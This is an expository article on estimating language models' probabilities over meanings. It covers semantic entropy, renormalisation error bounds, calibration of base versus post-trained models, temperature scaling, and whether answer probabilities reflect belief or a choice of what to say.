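To compute semantic probabilities, a researcher first decides which meanings count as different answers, adds a category for everything else, and chooses a rule that assigns each string to one of these categories. Adding up the probabilities of all the strings assigned to a meaning would give its exact semantic probability, but there are too many possible strings to do this. One option is to list likely wordings in advance and calculate the probability of each with the chain rule. These individual probabilities are exact, but each meaning's total leaves out any unlisted strings, so it is only a lower bound.

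The alternative is to sample many answers from the model, sort them by meaning and count how many have each meaning. Sampling picks up wordings that nobody thought of, but the counts are noisy. In *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, Dixon (2026) gives an example where three meanings have probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and 100 samples yield counts of 52, 38 and 10. Halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Sampling can also miss rare meanings, since a meaning with probability 0.01 is absent from 20 samples about 82% of the time.

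Sampling must also use the model's unaltered distribution. Many applications lower a setting called "temperature", which moves probability towards tokens that are already likely. At a temperature of zero, the model in the coin example would always answer "Tails", and counting its answers would give tails a probability of 100%.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known use of grouping is semantic entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that a model has made up. Their method samples several answers to the same question and puts two answers in one group if each implies the other. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, where $P(m\mid x)$ is the semantic probability of the meaning $m$ given the prompt $x$:

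$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_m P(m\mid x)\log P(m\mid x).$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. If a model names the same capital city in ten equally likely wordings, the entropy over strings is $\log 10$, or 2.30, but the semantic entropy is zero. In the coin example, if the other text counts as a single string, the entropy is 1.31 over strings and 0.93 over meanings. The difference of 0.38 is uncertainty about how to phrase heads.

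High semantic entropy indicates that the model could easily have given a different answer. Low semantic entropy is less informative, because a model that repeats the same false answer every time also has an entropy of zero. For the method to work, the group probabilities only have to be more spread out, on the whole, when answers are unreliable; they don't have to equal degrees of belief.

### Unexpressed mass

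Semantic entropy reduces the grouped probabilities to one number. Dixon keeps the whole distribution and asks whether it can be converted into the probabilities that the evidence supports. The researcher lists the possible states in advance, such as "urgent", "routine" and "insufficient information", and fixes which phrases express each one. Text that expresses none of them goes into a separate category, whose probability Dixon calls unexpressed mass. The method rescales the probabilities of the listed states to sum to one, but also reports the unexpressed mass.

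A theorem shows why that extra number matters. Let $M$ be the total probability of all strings that really express a declared state. Let $e$ be the total error before renormalising, whether it comes from strings in the wrong group, strings left out or miscalculated probabilities. If $e$ is smaller than $M$, the error after renormalising, summed over the states, is at most

$$\frac{2e}{M}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because the same error can affect both a state's total and the sum the method divides it by. With $e = 0.03$, the limit is 0.075 when $M$ is 0.80 but 0.30 when $M$ is 0.20. In the coin example, overlooking "It came up tails" makes $e = 0.04$ and $M = 0.94$, so the limit is 0.085. The actual error is 0.052.

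Probability can also be missing because a service didn't return it. Many services report only the most probable tokens at each step, and a researcher who records the rest as zero makes the result look more certain than it is. In an example from Dixon's companion paper, two of four states have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25, and the service returns nothing for the other two. The remaining 0.20 could be split between them in any way, so the paper reports the whole range of possibilities. In the coin example, if nobody has read the other text, the same approach puts the probability of heads between 0.55 and 0.65. Heads is still more probable, because tails can reach at most 0.45.

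### Calibrating the grouped probabilities

After grouping, Dixon fits a correction on cases where a separate statistical model, the reference model, supplies the right probabilities. For three states, the method takes the log of the ratio of each of two states' probabilities to the third's, then fits a linear function from the language model's log ratios to the reference model's. The correction's only input is the language model's probabilities, because a correction that also used the evidence could compute the answer without those probabilities.

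The correction works well only if the grouped probabilities respond strongly enough to the evidence. Suppose there are two states, and the log-odds from the language model equal $a$ times the log-odds that the evidence supports. When $a=1$, measuring a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50 raises the corrected probability by the same 0.01. When $a=0.05$, it raises the corrected probability from 0.50 to 0.69, so a small measurement error causes a large error in the corrected probability.

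The main experiment used 520 artificial financial scenarios. Each described company earnings, credit spreads, funding conditions, economic activity and market volatility. The reference model gave exact probabilities for three market states (favourable, weakening and severe stress). Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o mini, received the evidence, the prior probabilities and definitions of the states, and had to answer with the code A, B or C. Dixon measured the probabilities of the codes five times per scenario, fitted the correction on 240 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. He used the remaining scenarios to check the settings and decide how wide to make the uncertainty regions.

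The error measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Dixon's companion paper gives the results before and after correction:

| Model | Raw error | Corrected error | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.190 | 0.039 | 65.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.151 | 0.037 | 72.0% | 79.8% |

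Accuracy here refers only to the most probable state. Uncertainty regions meant to contain the reference probabilities 90% of the time did so in 94 of 100 test scenarios for GPT-4.1-mini and 90 for GPT-4o mini. Dixon found that variation between repeated measurements made up less than 2% of the remaining squared error, so more repeats would have helped little.

Each state had only one code, and the three codes' combined probability was always above 0.999999. The experiment therefore had no surface-form competition and almost no unexpressed mass, so it didn't test the grouping of free text. It does show that probabilities of meanings can be far from what the evidence supports even when the semantic proxy holds almost perfectly. The correlation between the entropy of the raw code probabilities and the entropy of the reference probabilities was about zero, but it was 0.74 after correction. Because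 each state had one code, the raw entropy is the semantic entropy, so on this task semantic entropy did not track how uncertain the evidence left the question.

A second experiment used phrases for the states instead of arbitrary codes. Dixon compiled short market commentaries from Federal Reserve data series, including share prices and bond yields, and checked by hand whether each commentary supported "risk-on", "mixed", "risk-off" or "unsure". On 200 test records, phrase probabilities gave the right label 88.5% of the time, against 81.5% for probabilities the same model stated in its answers. The labels did not depend on what markets did afterwards.

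### A case where the raw probabilities favour another state

In one test scenario, Dixon gave the models a prior of 50% for the favourable state, 30% for weakening and 20% for severe stress. Earnings were strong, credit spreads were tight, funding conditions were normal, activity was expanding and volatility was elevated. Both models chose a different state from the reference model:

| Source of the probabilities | Favourable | Weakening | Severe stress |
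|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, raw | 0.026 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, corrected | 0.805 | 0.194 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini, raw | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini, corrected | 0.770 | 0.229 | 0.001 |

Dixon's explanation is that two of the five clues, normal funding and elevated volatility, literally matched the definition of a weakening market. The reference model instead combined all five clues with the prior. In another scenario with the same prior and evidence, except that funding was easy, GPT-4.1-mini gave the favourable state a probability of 0.349, still far below the reference value of 0.993.

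The correction could undo much of the error because the error was systematic. Over the 100 test scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini gave the favourable state an average probability of 0.184, while the reference average was 0.400. The correction had learned to move probability towards that state. But it can't restore information that the raw probabilities have lost, because two scenarios with identical raw probabilities always get the same corrected ones.

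None of this shows what GPT-4.1-mini believed. It may have been 97% confident that the market was weakening and reported that truthfully, or it may have matched words in the definitions without holding any such belief. The corrected value of 0.805 is an estimate of the probability the reference model would give, with the language model used as a measuring instrument. If the raw report was truthful, the correction made the number more accurate but moved it away from what GPT-4.1-mini believed.

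### Converting tokens into validity events

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* doesn't add synonyms together but converts each token's probability separately into a probability that the token is acceptable. The conversion starts from the nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. If $H$ is the entropy of the nucleus, a token with raw probability $p$ gets the converted probability $\hat p$, where

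$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = e^{H}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor $e^H$ is roughly the number of plausible alternatives, so the conversion multiplies a token's odds by that number. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, $e^H$ is 10, the odds of each token rise from 1/9 to 10/9, and its converted probability is 0.53. A token about as probable as a typical candidate therefore ends up near one half.

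In the paper's "airplane" example, the nucleus has an effective size of about 53 words after "A computer is not an" and 61 after "A computer is an". The reported 0.58 for the negative context seems to be wrong, since the printed raw probability of 0.0055 would convert to 0.23, while 0.58 would require a raw probability of 0.0255. Both 0.23 and 0.58 are still far higher than the result for the affirmative context, which is only about 0.002.

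Every token in a context gets the same multiplier, so the conversion never changes their order and would leave "Tails" ahead of "Heads" in the coin example. It also raises the probability of a rare synonym only slightly. If two equally acceptable words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer one converts to only 0.13. The method corrects for the number of alternatives but doesn't identify which of them mean the same thing. It handles only single-token completions, so it doesn't cover paraphrases of a whole sentence.

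The researchers used the converted probabilities to test whether models respect logical relations between statements. They generated five sets of about 500 to 1,000 examples each from databases of facts, and tested 12 pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In one set, exactly one of a statement and its negation must be valid, such as "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog". A model passes an example if its probability of satisfying the relation is higher than it would be if every completion had a probability of one half. Models passed only 16% to 23% of the negation examples, and 9% to 32% of the examples requiring that a place not be in two countries at once.

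Larger models often did worse on implications such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal." In Google's Gemma 3 family, the pass rate fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest. The largest model gave the broader conclusion a converted probability 0.24 lower, on average, than the specific premise. Such numbers would be incoherent as degrees of belief, because a golden retriever can't be more likely to be a dog than to be a mammal. But people may well write "dog" more often than "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a", so the numbers make sense as predictions of text. The paper warns against concluding that larger models reason worse.

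The scoring rule also affects these results. If the premise and conclusion have converted probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, a model fails an implication only when $p_1(1-p_2)$ is at least 1/4. A model that gives "dog" less than 0.25 therefore passes whatever it gives "mammal". For two statements of which exactly one should be valid, the probability of satisfying the relation exceeds one half by

$$-\tfrac12(1-2p_1)(1-2p_2),$$

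which is positive only when one converted probability is above 0.5 and the other below it. A model with 0.45 for the true statement and 0.01 for the false one fails, even though it clearly favours the true one. The low pass rates on negation thus depend partly on where the conversion places the midpoint. The researchers report that their findings were stable for nucleus shares between 80% and 95%.

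### Hedges, multiple claims and the choice of judge

Grouping works best when each string has one clear meaning. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" belongs. Suppose a model answers "Heads" 40% of the time, "Probably heads" 40% of the time and "Tails" 20% of the time. If the hedged answer counts as heads, the probability of heads is 80%, but under this rule a model that always says "Probably heads" looks completely certain. If the hedged answer counts as a separate meaning, the probability of heads is 40%. If "probably" is taken to mean 70% and the hedged answer is split between the two sides, the probability of heads is 68%, but this figure mixes the probability that the model produces certain words with the probability that those words express.

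Wagner and Abend also point out that real answers often describe many events. Two biographies may both say that someone was born in Lyon but differ on what she studied, so their overall meanings differ. Ten yes-or-no claims have 1,024 possible combinations, and two sampled answers may rarely match on all ten. Grouping the answers separately for each claim avoids this, but some answers may not mention the claim at all. Suppose 60% of the answers give Lyon as the birthplace, 5% give Paris and 35% don't mention it. The probability of Lyon is 0.60 if the answers that omit the birthplace are included and 0.92 if they are excluded. Neither figure is clearly the model's belief, because leaving out a fact is different from doubting it.

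A person or another model must also judge which strings mean the same thing. If half the answers to a question about a date are "1994" and half are "the 1990s", a strict judge finds two meanings and a semantic entropy of 0.69, while a lenient judge finds one meaning and an entropy of zero. Dixon notes that repeated measurements can't expose a bad grouping, because they repeat the same mistake. In a simulation by Dixon, putting 5% of the answers in the wrong group raised the typical error only from 0.165 to 0.186, but the systematic part of the error rose from 0.006 to 0.037, and more samples would not remove that part. Dixon's safeguard is to decide the groups before looking at the test results, which prevents researchers from choosing a grouping that makes their results look good but doesn't ensure that the grouping is right.

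### Sensitivity to the prompt

Grouping strings by meaning cancels the effect of a prompt that only moves probability between synonyms, but not the effect of one that moves probability from one meaning to another. Dixon tested this on 24 of the financial scenarios by changing the prompt while keeping the information the same. After paraphrasing, the corrected probabilities stayed within a margin set in advance in 93.8% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for GPT-4o mini. When Dixon put the evidence before the definitions of the states, those figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%.

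A measurement could also be stable because it does not respond to the evidence, so Dixon changed the evidence. Contradicting one of the clues moved the corrected probabilities in the right direction in 95.8% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and in all cases for GPT-4o mini. An irrelevant administrative sentence had a much smaller effect, although that test used only 12 scenarios per model.

If a prompt shifts the answers consistently, a correction can compensate. In Dixon's simulation, an uncorrected shift raised the typical error from 0.165 to 0.235, and a correction set before the test reduced it to 0.174. The correction has to be estimated for each prompt format from cases where the right probabilities are already known.

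## Do models trained on tokens become calibrated about meanings?

The post-trained models in Dixon's experiments needed a fitted correction before their grouped probabilities came close to what the evidence supported. Base models may not need one. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated about the meanings of their answers when they answer directly, although pretraining scores them only on tokens. This is the strongest evidence for using token probabilities to learn about meanings. Their experiments covered short answers to factual and mathematical questions, and also showed poor calibration in many post-trained models and in answers that follow step-by-step reasoning.

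Earlier evidence mostly concerned single tokens. Researchers often cite Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In those tests the token for A, B, C or D is the whole answer, so the results don't show whether a model is also calibrated when it can phrase an answer in many ways.

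### How to measure calibration over meanings

The test first samples many answers to one question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's distribution unaltered. A rule called $B$ then assigns each answer to a class, normally one class per meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest class. Its semantic accuracy on that question is 1 if the largest class contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

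Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 50 times. In various wordings, 35 answers give Canberra, 12 give Sydney and 3 give Melbourne. The semantic confidence is 35/50, or 0.70, and the semantic accuracy is 1. Calibration then compares confidence with accuracy over a large set of questions. Let $\pi_x(k)$ be the semantic probability of class $k$ for question $x$, let $k^*$ be the most probable class, and let $y$ be the reference answer. The model is $B$-confidence-calibrated if, for every confidence level $v$,

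$$\Pr\big(B_x(y) = k^* \,\big|\, \pi_x(k^*) = v\big) = v.$$

Here is an invented result for 100 questions:

| Semantic confidence | Questions | Top answer correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |

This model is calibrated when its confidence is 0.90, overconfident at 0.70 and underconfident at 0.50. Its average confidence (0.74) is close to its average accuracy (0.72) because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel out. Its calibration error, the average size of the error in each confidence group weighted by the group's number of questions, is 0.06.

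The definition covers only the top answer. If a model gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.20, the definition doesn't require second-ranked answers with a probability of 0.20 to be right 20% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration of the whole distribution is too much to expect, because it is impractical even to measure when there are many possible answers.

### Why lowering token loss can calibrate meanings

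Suppose that whenever a base model is 70% confident in a meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model's log loss would be lower if, on all such questions, it multiplied the probability of every string with that meaning by 0.643 and then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to one. The odds on that meaning would fall from 7:3 to 3:2, a probability of 0.60.

Wording drops out of the calculation, because the change multiplies every wording of the top meaning by the same factor. The average loss per answer falls by

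$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

The same reasoning works for any confidence $v$ and accuracy $a$. If the model multiplies the strings in the top class by $e^t$ and rescales, its average loss changes by

$$\log(1 - v + v e^t) - a t.$$

The slope of this expression at $t=0$, where the model is unchanged, is $v - a$. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small negative $t$ lowers the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small positive $t$ does. When the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no value of $t$ lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that, in general, a model is perfectly $B$-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no reweighting of this kind, chosen separately for each confidence level, would lower its loss on them. They call the second condition local loss optimality.

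The theorem holds for any rule $B$, even one that sorts answers by their first letter, so it doesn't depend on the classes being meanings. If anything makes meanings special, it has to come from the next steps of the argument.

Another theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal. For log loss, it implies that an average calibration error of $\delta$ leaves at least $2\delta^2$ of avoidable loss per answer. An error of 0.10 therefore leaves at least 0.02, but an error of 0.01 may leave as little as 0.0002. Training to reduce loss therefore creates an incentive to remove large calibration errors, but very little incentive to remove small ones.

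The next assumption is that pretraining leaves no easy way to lower the loss. Nobody has proved this for real language models, but Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues about a similar case. Under that theorem, the network with the lowest loss among slightly larger networks can't be improved by changes that a small network can represent. The assumption is fairly weak, because it allows a model to miss many difficult improvements. It would also explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident. Their developers often keep training to reduce the error rate while the log loss on new images rises, whereas developers of language models watch the loss and stop before that happens.

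### The model must be able to predict its own answer

Lowering the probability of a meaning is harder for a language model than for a classifier, because the model has no single output for "Canberra". It has to change the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first, which it generates before the rest of the answer exists. Suppose the model opens its answers about Australia with one of three words. The table shows how the probabilities of those words would have to change to lower the probability of Canberra from 0.70 to 0.60.

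| Opening word | Old probability | Chance that the answer ends up as Canberra | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.20 |

"The" could begin either answer, so its multiplier lies between the other two. The general multiplier is $1 + (e^t - 1)g$, where $g$ is the chance that an answer with a given opening has the top meaning. After "The", the same rule lowers the chance of Canberra from 0.70 to 0.60, so Canberra's new total probability is $0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.60$. Canberra is correct, so the change makes the forecast for this question worse, but it improves the average over all questions with a confidence of 0.70.

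Theorem 10 shows that the change needs only a small calculation on top of the original model if the values of $g$ are available. The model must therefore be able to estimate well which meaning its answer will have, before the first token and at every later one. It doesn't need to predict which meaning is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a test by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They train the adapter to reproduce the distribution of the model's answers over meanings, given only the question. If the adapter learns this easily, the theory predicts that the model will be well calibrated. The test doesn't require correct answers, so in principle researchers could use it to predict calibration on questions that nobody has answered yet.

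For this mechanism to apply, developers must have trained the model with log loss, the questions must resemble its training data, and the model must be able to predict the meaning of its answer from the question. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where the second condition fails. Only the equivalence in Theorem 7 has a complete proof. The other steps have proofs of weaker versions, so much of the support for the mechanism has to come from experiments.

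### Base models that answer directly

The experiments covered about 60 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, along with Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers used four datasets with open-ended questions:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems in words
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mainly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
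- SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

For each dataset, the researchers took up to 10,000 questions and sampled 50 answers to each. The prompts included five worked examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. In the full-sentence prompts for GSM8K, the researchers varied the structure of the example sentences to encourage different wordings. They used software to extract the final number from most mathematical answers. For other answers, they used the model Qwen3-14B to extract the core of each one and identify which had the same meaning. They measured error with a smoothed version of expected calibration error, comparable to one with groups 0.05 wide.

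The theory predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nearly all were, on all four datasets, and models with fewer than a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. A base model's calibration error did not correlate with its accuracy. This differs from earlier multiple-choice results, where larger models tended to be better calibrated.

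The full-sentence answers matter most for the semantic proxy because a sentence can be worded in many ways. Grouping these answers by meaning still gave probabilities that matched accuracy about as well as those of one-word answers. This result supports using semantic probabilities, but not using the probability of a single string in their place.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the adapter test on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all three answer styles. Where the adapter reproduced the model's distribution closely, the calibration error was also low. Most of the large errors occurred when the model reasoned before answering, which could affect calibration for other reasons too. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are more telling evidence, because the adapter reproduced their distribution poorly and the calibration error was high even though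 the model answered directly. The theory can explain this exception to the simpler rule that base models are calibrated. However, the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one dataset.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Whether the theory predicts calibration after post-training depends on what the training optimises. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, uses log loss, so the argument for calibration still applies to questions like those in the examples. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, though it doesn't rule it out.

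Training a model to maximise a reward would tend to make it overconfident. Suppose that, for each question, the best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 40% chance, and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time has an average reward of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If it always gives the best answer, its average reward rises to 0.60. Its semantic confidence is then 1.00 and its accuracy 0.60, so its calibration error is 0.40.

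Many of the post-trained models in the experiments were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. The developers of these released models had often combined several kinds of training, which makes it hard to tell which kind caused the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

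This comparison supports the distinction between losses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas reinforcement learning in the usual sense scores answers that the model generates during training. An earlier version of the paper attributes the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning". The abstract published by ICLR refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures", which is closer to what the experiments compared. The loss of calibration counts as a fault only if a post-trained model's answer probabilities are supposed to express belief.

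### Answers after chain-of-thought reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration here either, even in base models. On a hard problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the steps, which is why the steps help.

Base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on both mathematics datasets. Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated on the same datasets, so the difficulty of mathematics was not the cause. The models that reasoned first were underconfident, unlike most post-trained models, which were overconfident.

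This happened because the test scores the most common answer. Suppose that on every problem, 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is always correct, so accuracy is 1.00, but confidence is only 0.60 because that is the answer's share of the attempts. This confidence matches the accuracy of a single attempt and is too low only as a forecast for the most common answer.

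Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Many current systems combine reinforcement learning with long reasoning, so two of the theory's conditions fail for them. The experiments give no reason to expect the good calibration of base models to carry over to such systems.

### Repairing calibration with one temperature

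The errors can be large in post-trained models. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared seven ways of computing a confidence from the groups.

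They note that earlier work on semantic entropy had mostly measured discrimination, meaning how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is independent of calibration. A model that gives 0.5 to both a right answer and a wrong one is calibrated, but its scores don't separate the two. If it gives 0.99 to the right answer and 0.90 to the wrong one, its scores separate them perfectly, but it is badly overconfident.

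The proposed remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all of a language model's token scores by one number $\tau$ before the model converts them into probabilities. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, setting $\tau = 2$ reduces the odds from 9 to $\sqrt{9} = 3$, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Lamb and colleagues fitted $\tau$ separately for each model and dataset, using about 60,000 questions with known answers. The fitting used only tokens, and they then checked whether it improved calibration over meanings.

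The table lists calibration errors when confidence is the share of sampled answers in the largest group. Earlier studies used fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0.

| Dataset | Model | Errors at the two fixed temperatures | Fitted temperature | Error after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.070 and 0.184 | 1.26 | 0.049 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.165 and 0.308 | 1.80 | 0.080 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral | 0.062 and 0.175 | 1.18 | 0.064 |
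| Natural Questions | Llama | 0.158 and 0.356 | 2.00 | 0.057 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 0.319 and 0.487 | 2.41 | 0.155 |
| Natural Questions | Ministral | 0.087 and 0.300 | 1.70 | 0.055 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 0.042 and 0.047 | 1.38 | 0.049 |
| SQuAD | Qwen | 0.050 and 0.051 | 1.75 | 0.058 |
| SQuAD | Ministral | 0.060 and 0.081 | 1.09 | 0.104 |

The paper attributes the larger errors on TriviaQA and Natural Questions to a temperature of 1.0, but its labels for the two fixed temperatures are probably swapped. For Ministral on TriviaQA, several of the other confidence measures had a fitted temperature of exactly 1.00, and most of the resulting errors nearly match the row labelled 0.5. Larger errors at 0.5 would also make more sense, because a low temperature makes an overconfident model more overconfident.

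On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where models answer from memory, fitting reduced the error in five of six cases and left the sixth almost unchanged. The improvement was largest on Natural Questions. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, fitting didn't improve calibration and made it clearly worse for Ministral. The models answered about 95% of those questions correctly, so even complete certainty would have given an error of only about 0.05, and a higher temperature could easily make them underconfident.

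Discrimination still improved on SQuAD. Lamb and colleagues measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. With Qwen's semantic entropy as the score, that chance rose from 0.67 at the better fixed temperature to 0.78 after fitting.

A single temperature also did better than more flexible methods in most cases. For Llama on Natural Questions, the error was 0.057 with one fitted temperature and 0.149 with a method that chooses a temperature for each token. Lamb and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. The flexible method can lower its loss by adjusting the temperature on common filler words that have little to do with the answer, whereas a single temperature has to work for the whole sequence.

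### Why both results can hold

Nakkiran and colleagues find models calibrated over meanings and Lamb and colleagues find them miscalibrated, but the miscalibration doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. All three models in Lamb and colleagues' temperature study also appear among the post-trained models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, and the theory makes no prediction about whether such models are calibrated. The papers can seem to disagree partly because they use the word "base" differently. Lamb and colleagues use it for an instruction-tuned model before recalibration, while Nakkiran and colleagues use it for a model that has had no post-training.

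Sampling at a fixed temperature below 1 adds to the error. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces the first about 84% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated base model would look overconfident if researchers sampled from it this way.

The measures of confidence differ too. The share of sampled answers, used in the table above, estimates the semantic probability that Nakkiran and colleagues study. The other six measures in the temperature study use length-normalised likelihoods, which replace a string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A string of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of 0.0625 but a normalised likelihood of 0.5. Adding these values within each group and rescaling them gives a score that may be useful, but it isn't the probability that the model will express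 a meaning, and the theory doesn't predict its calibration.

Small samples also inflate confidence. If a model gives two meanings exactly equal probability, the more common meaning will make up about 62% of ten sampled answers on average, but only about 56% of fifty. Lamb and colleagues found that calibration improved as they took more samples, with most of the improvement reached by about ten.

The success of temperature scaling fits Nakkiran and colleagues' mechanism well. After post-training, adjusting a single temperature can still easily reduce the model's log loss, and doing so brings the model closer to calibration. One number can't correct every kind of error, as the remaining error of 0.155 for Qwen on Natural Questions suggests. The best temperature also depends on the questions. The best temperature for Llama was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, so the TriviaQA setting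 would probably leave it overconfident on Natural Questions.

### Calibrated meanings and truthful reports

Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem compares a model's answers with reference answers and does not involve a latent belief. Meeting its condition that the model can predict its own answers does not show that the model has one. An adapter that predicts 70% Canberra and 30% Sydney has learned what the model tends to write, which we can already see by sampling. The model could meet the condition while holding a different belief about Australia's capital, or none.

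A calibrated model can also leave out information it has, like the forecaster who sees the radar but announces a 30% chance of rain every day. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.70 on each of 100 questions, but information inside the network separates 50 questions where that answer has a 90% chance of being right from 50 where it has a 50% chance. The model is calibrated across the 100 questions, but if that information is its belief, none of its 100 reports is truthful.

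A partial reply is that training on log loss pushes a model to use such information. Using it here would lower the loss by about 0.10 per answer, more than four times the gain from correcting 0.70 to 0.60 in the earlier example. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that their theory extends in this direction, so that a model should match its training distribution on every feature that is easy to learn. They don't test this in their experiments, because they group questions only by the model's confidence and never look for information that its answers fail to reflect.

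Even then, the argument would cover only predictions of text. In a trivia dataset, the correct answer is usually the one most people write, so a model that reports its belief about the world and one that reproduces common answers can be equally well calibrated. Questions about popular misconceptions would distinguish the two, because the common answer to them is wrong.

Temperature scaling, like Dixon's correction, can make a report more accurate and less truthful. It doesn't change the network, so any belief Qwen has about a trivia question is the same at a temperature of 1.0 as at 1.8. The reported probabilities differ, so at most one can equal that belief. Lamb and colleagues use 1.8 because the probabilities then match the reference answers better, but if Qwen's beliefs are themselves overconfident, the truthful report may be the one at 1.0.

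## Do answer probabilities express belief or a choice of what to say?

A quiz contestant who is 60% sure of an answer would still give it every time if the host asked the question a hundred times. The identical answers show what the contestant has decided to say, and a listener would be wrong to take them for certainty. Wagner and Abend similarly argue in *Express Your Doubts* (ICML 2026) that the probability of an answer describes how a model responds to a prompt, and that researchers often mistake it for the probability that the answer is true.

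### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

The objection starts from two statistical tasks. Distribution estimation means matching the frequencies with which a source produces its outputs. Response prediction means giving the single output most likely to be right. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, a good estimator gives heads a probability of 0.60, while a good predictor outputs "heads" every time, so nobody could work out how biased the coin is from the predictor's answers.

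In pretraining, a model learns to estimate the distribution of text, but people who ask a chat assistant a question want a correct response. Wagner and Abend also describe a third task, estimating the chances of events from what people write about them. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about it mention heads 80% of the time. The ideal probability for "heads" then depends on the task. It is 0.80 for continuing text as people would, 0.60 for estimating the coin's chance of landing heads, and 1.00 for giving the likelier result of the next toss.

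In a 2023 study, Hu and Levy compared the probability of "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet" with the probability of "are" when a prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow. They held that a perfect model would give the same probabilities both times. Wagner and Abend disagree. If "are" follows those words in 70% of texts, its probability as a continuation should be 0.70. But "are" is always the correct answer to the question, so its probability there should be close to 1, and a gap between the two doesn't indicate a defect in the model.

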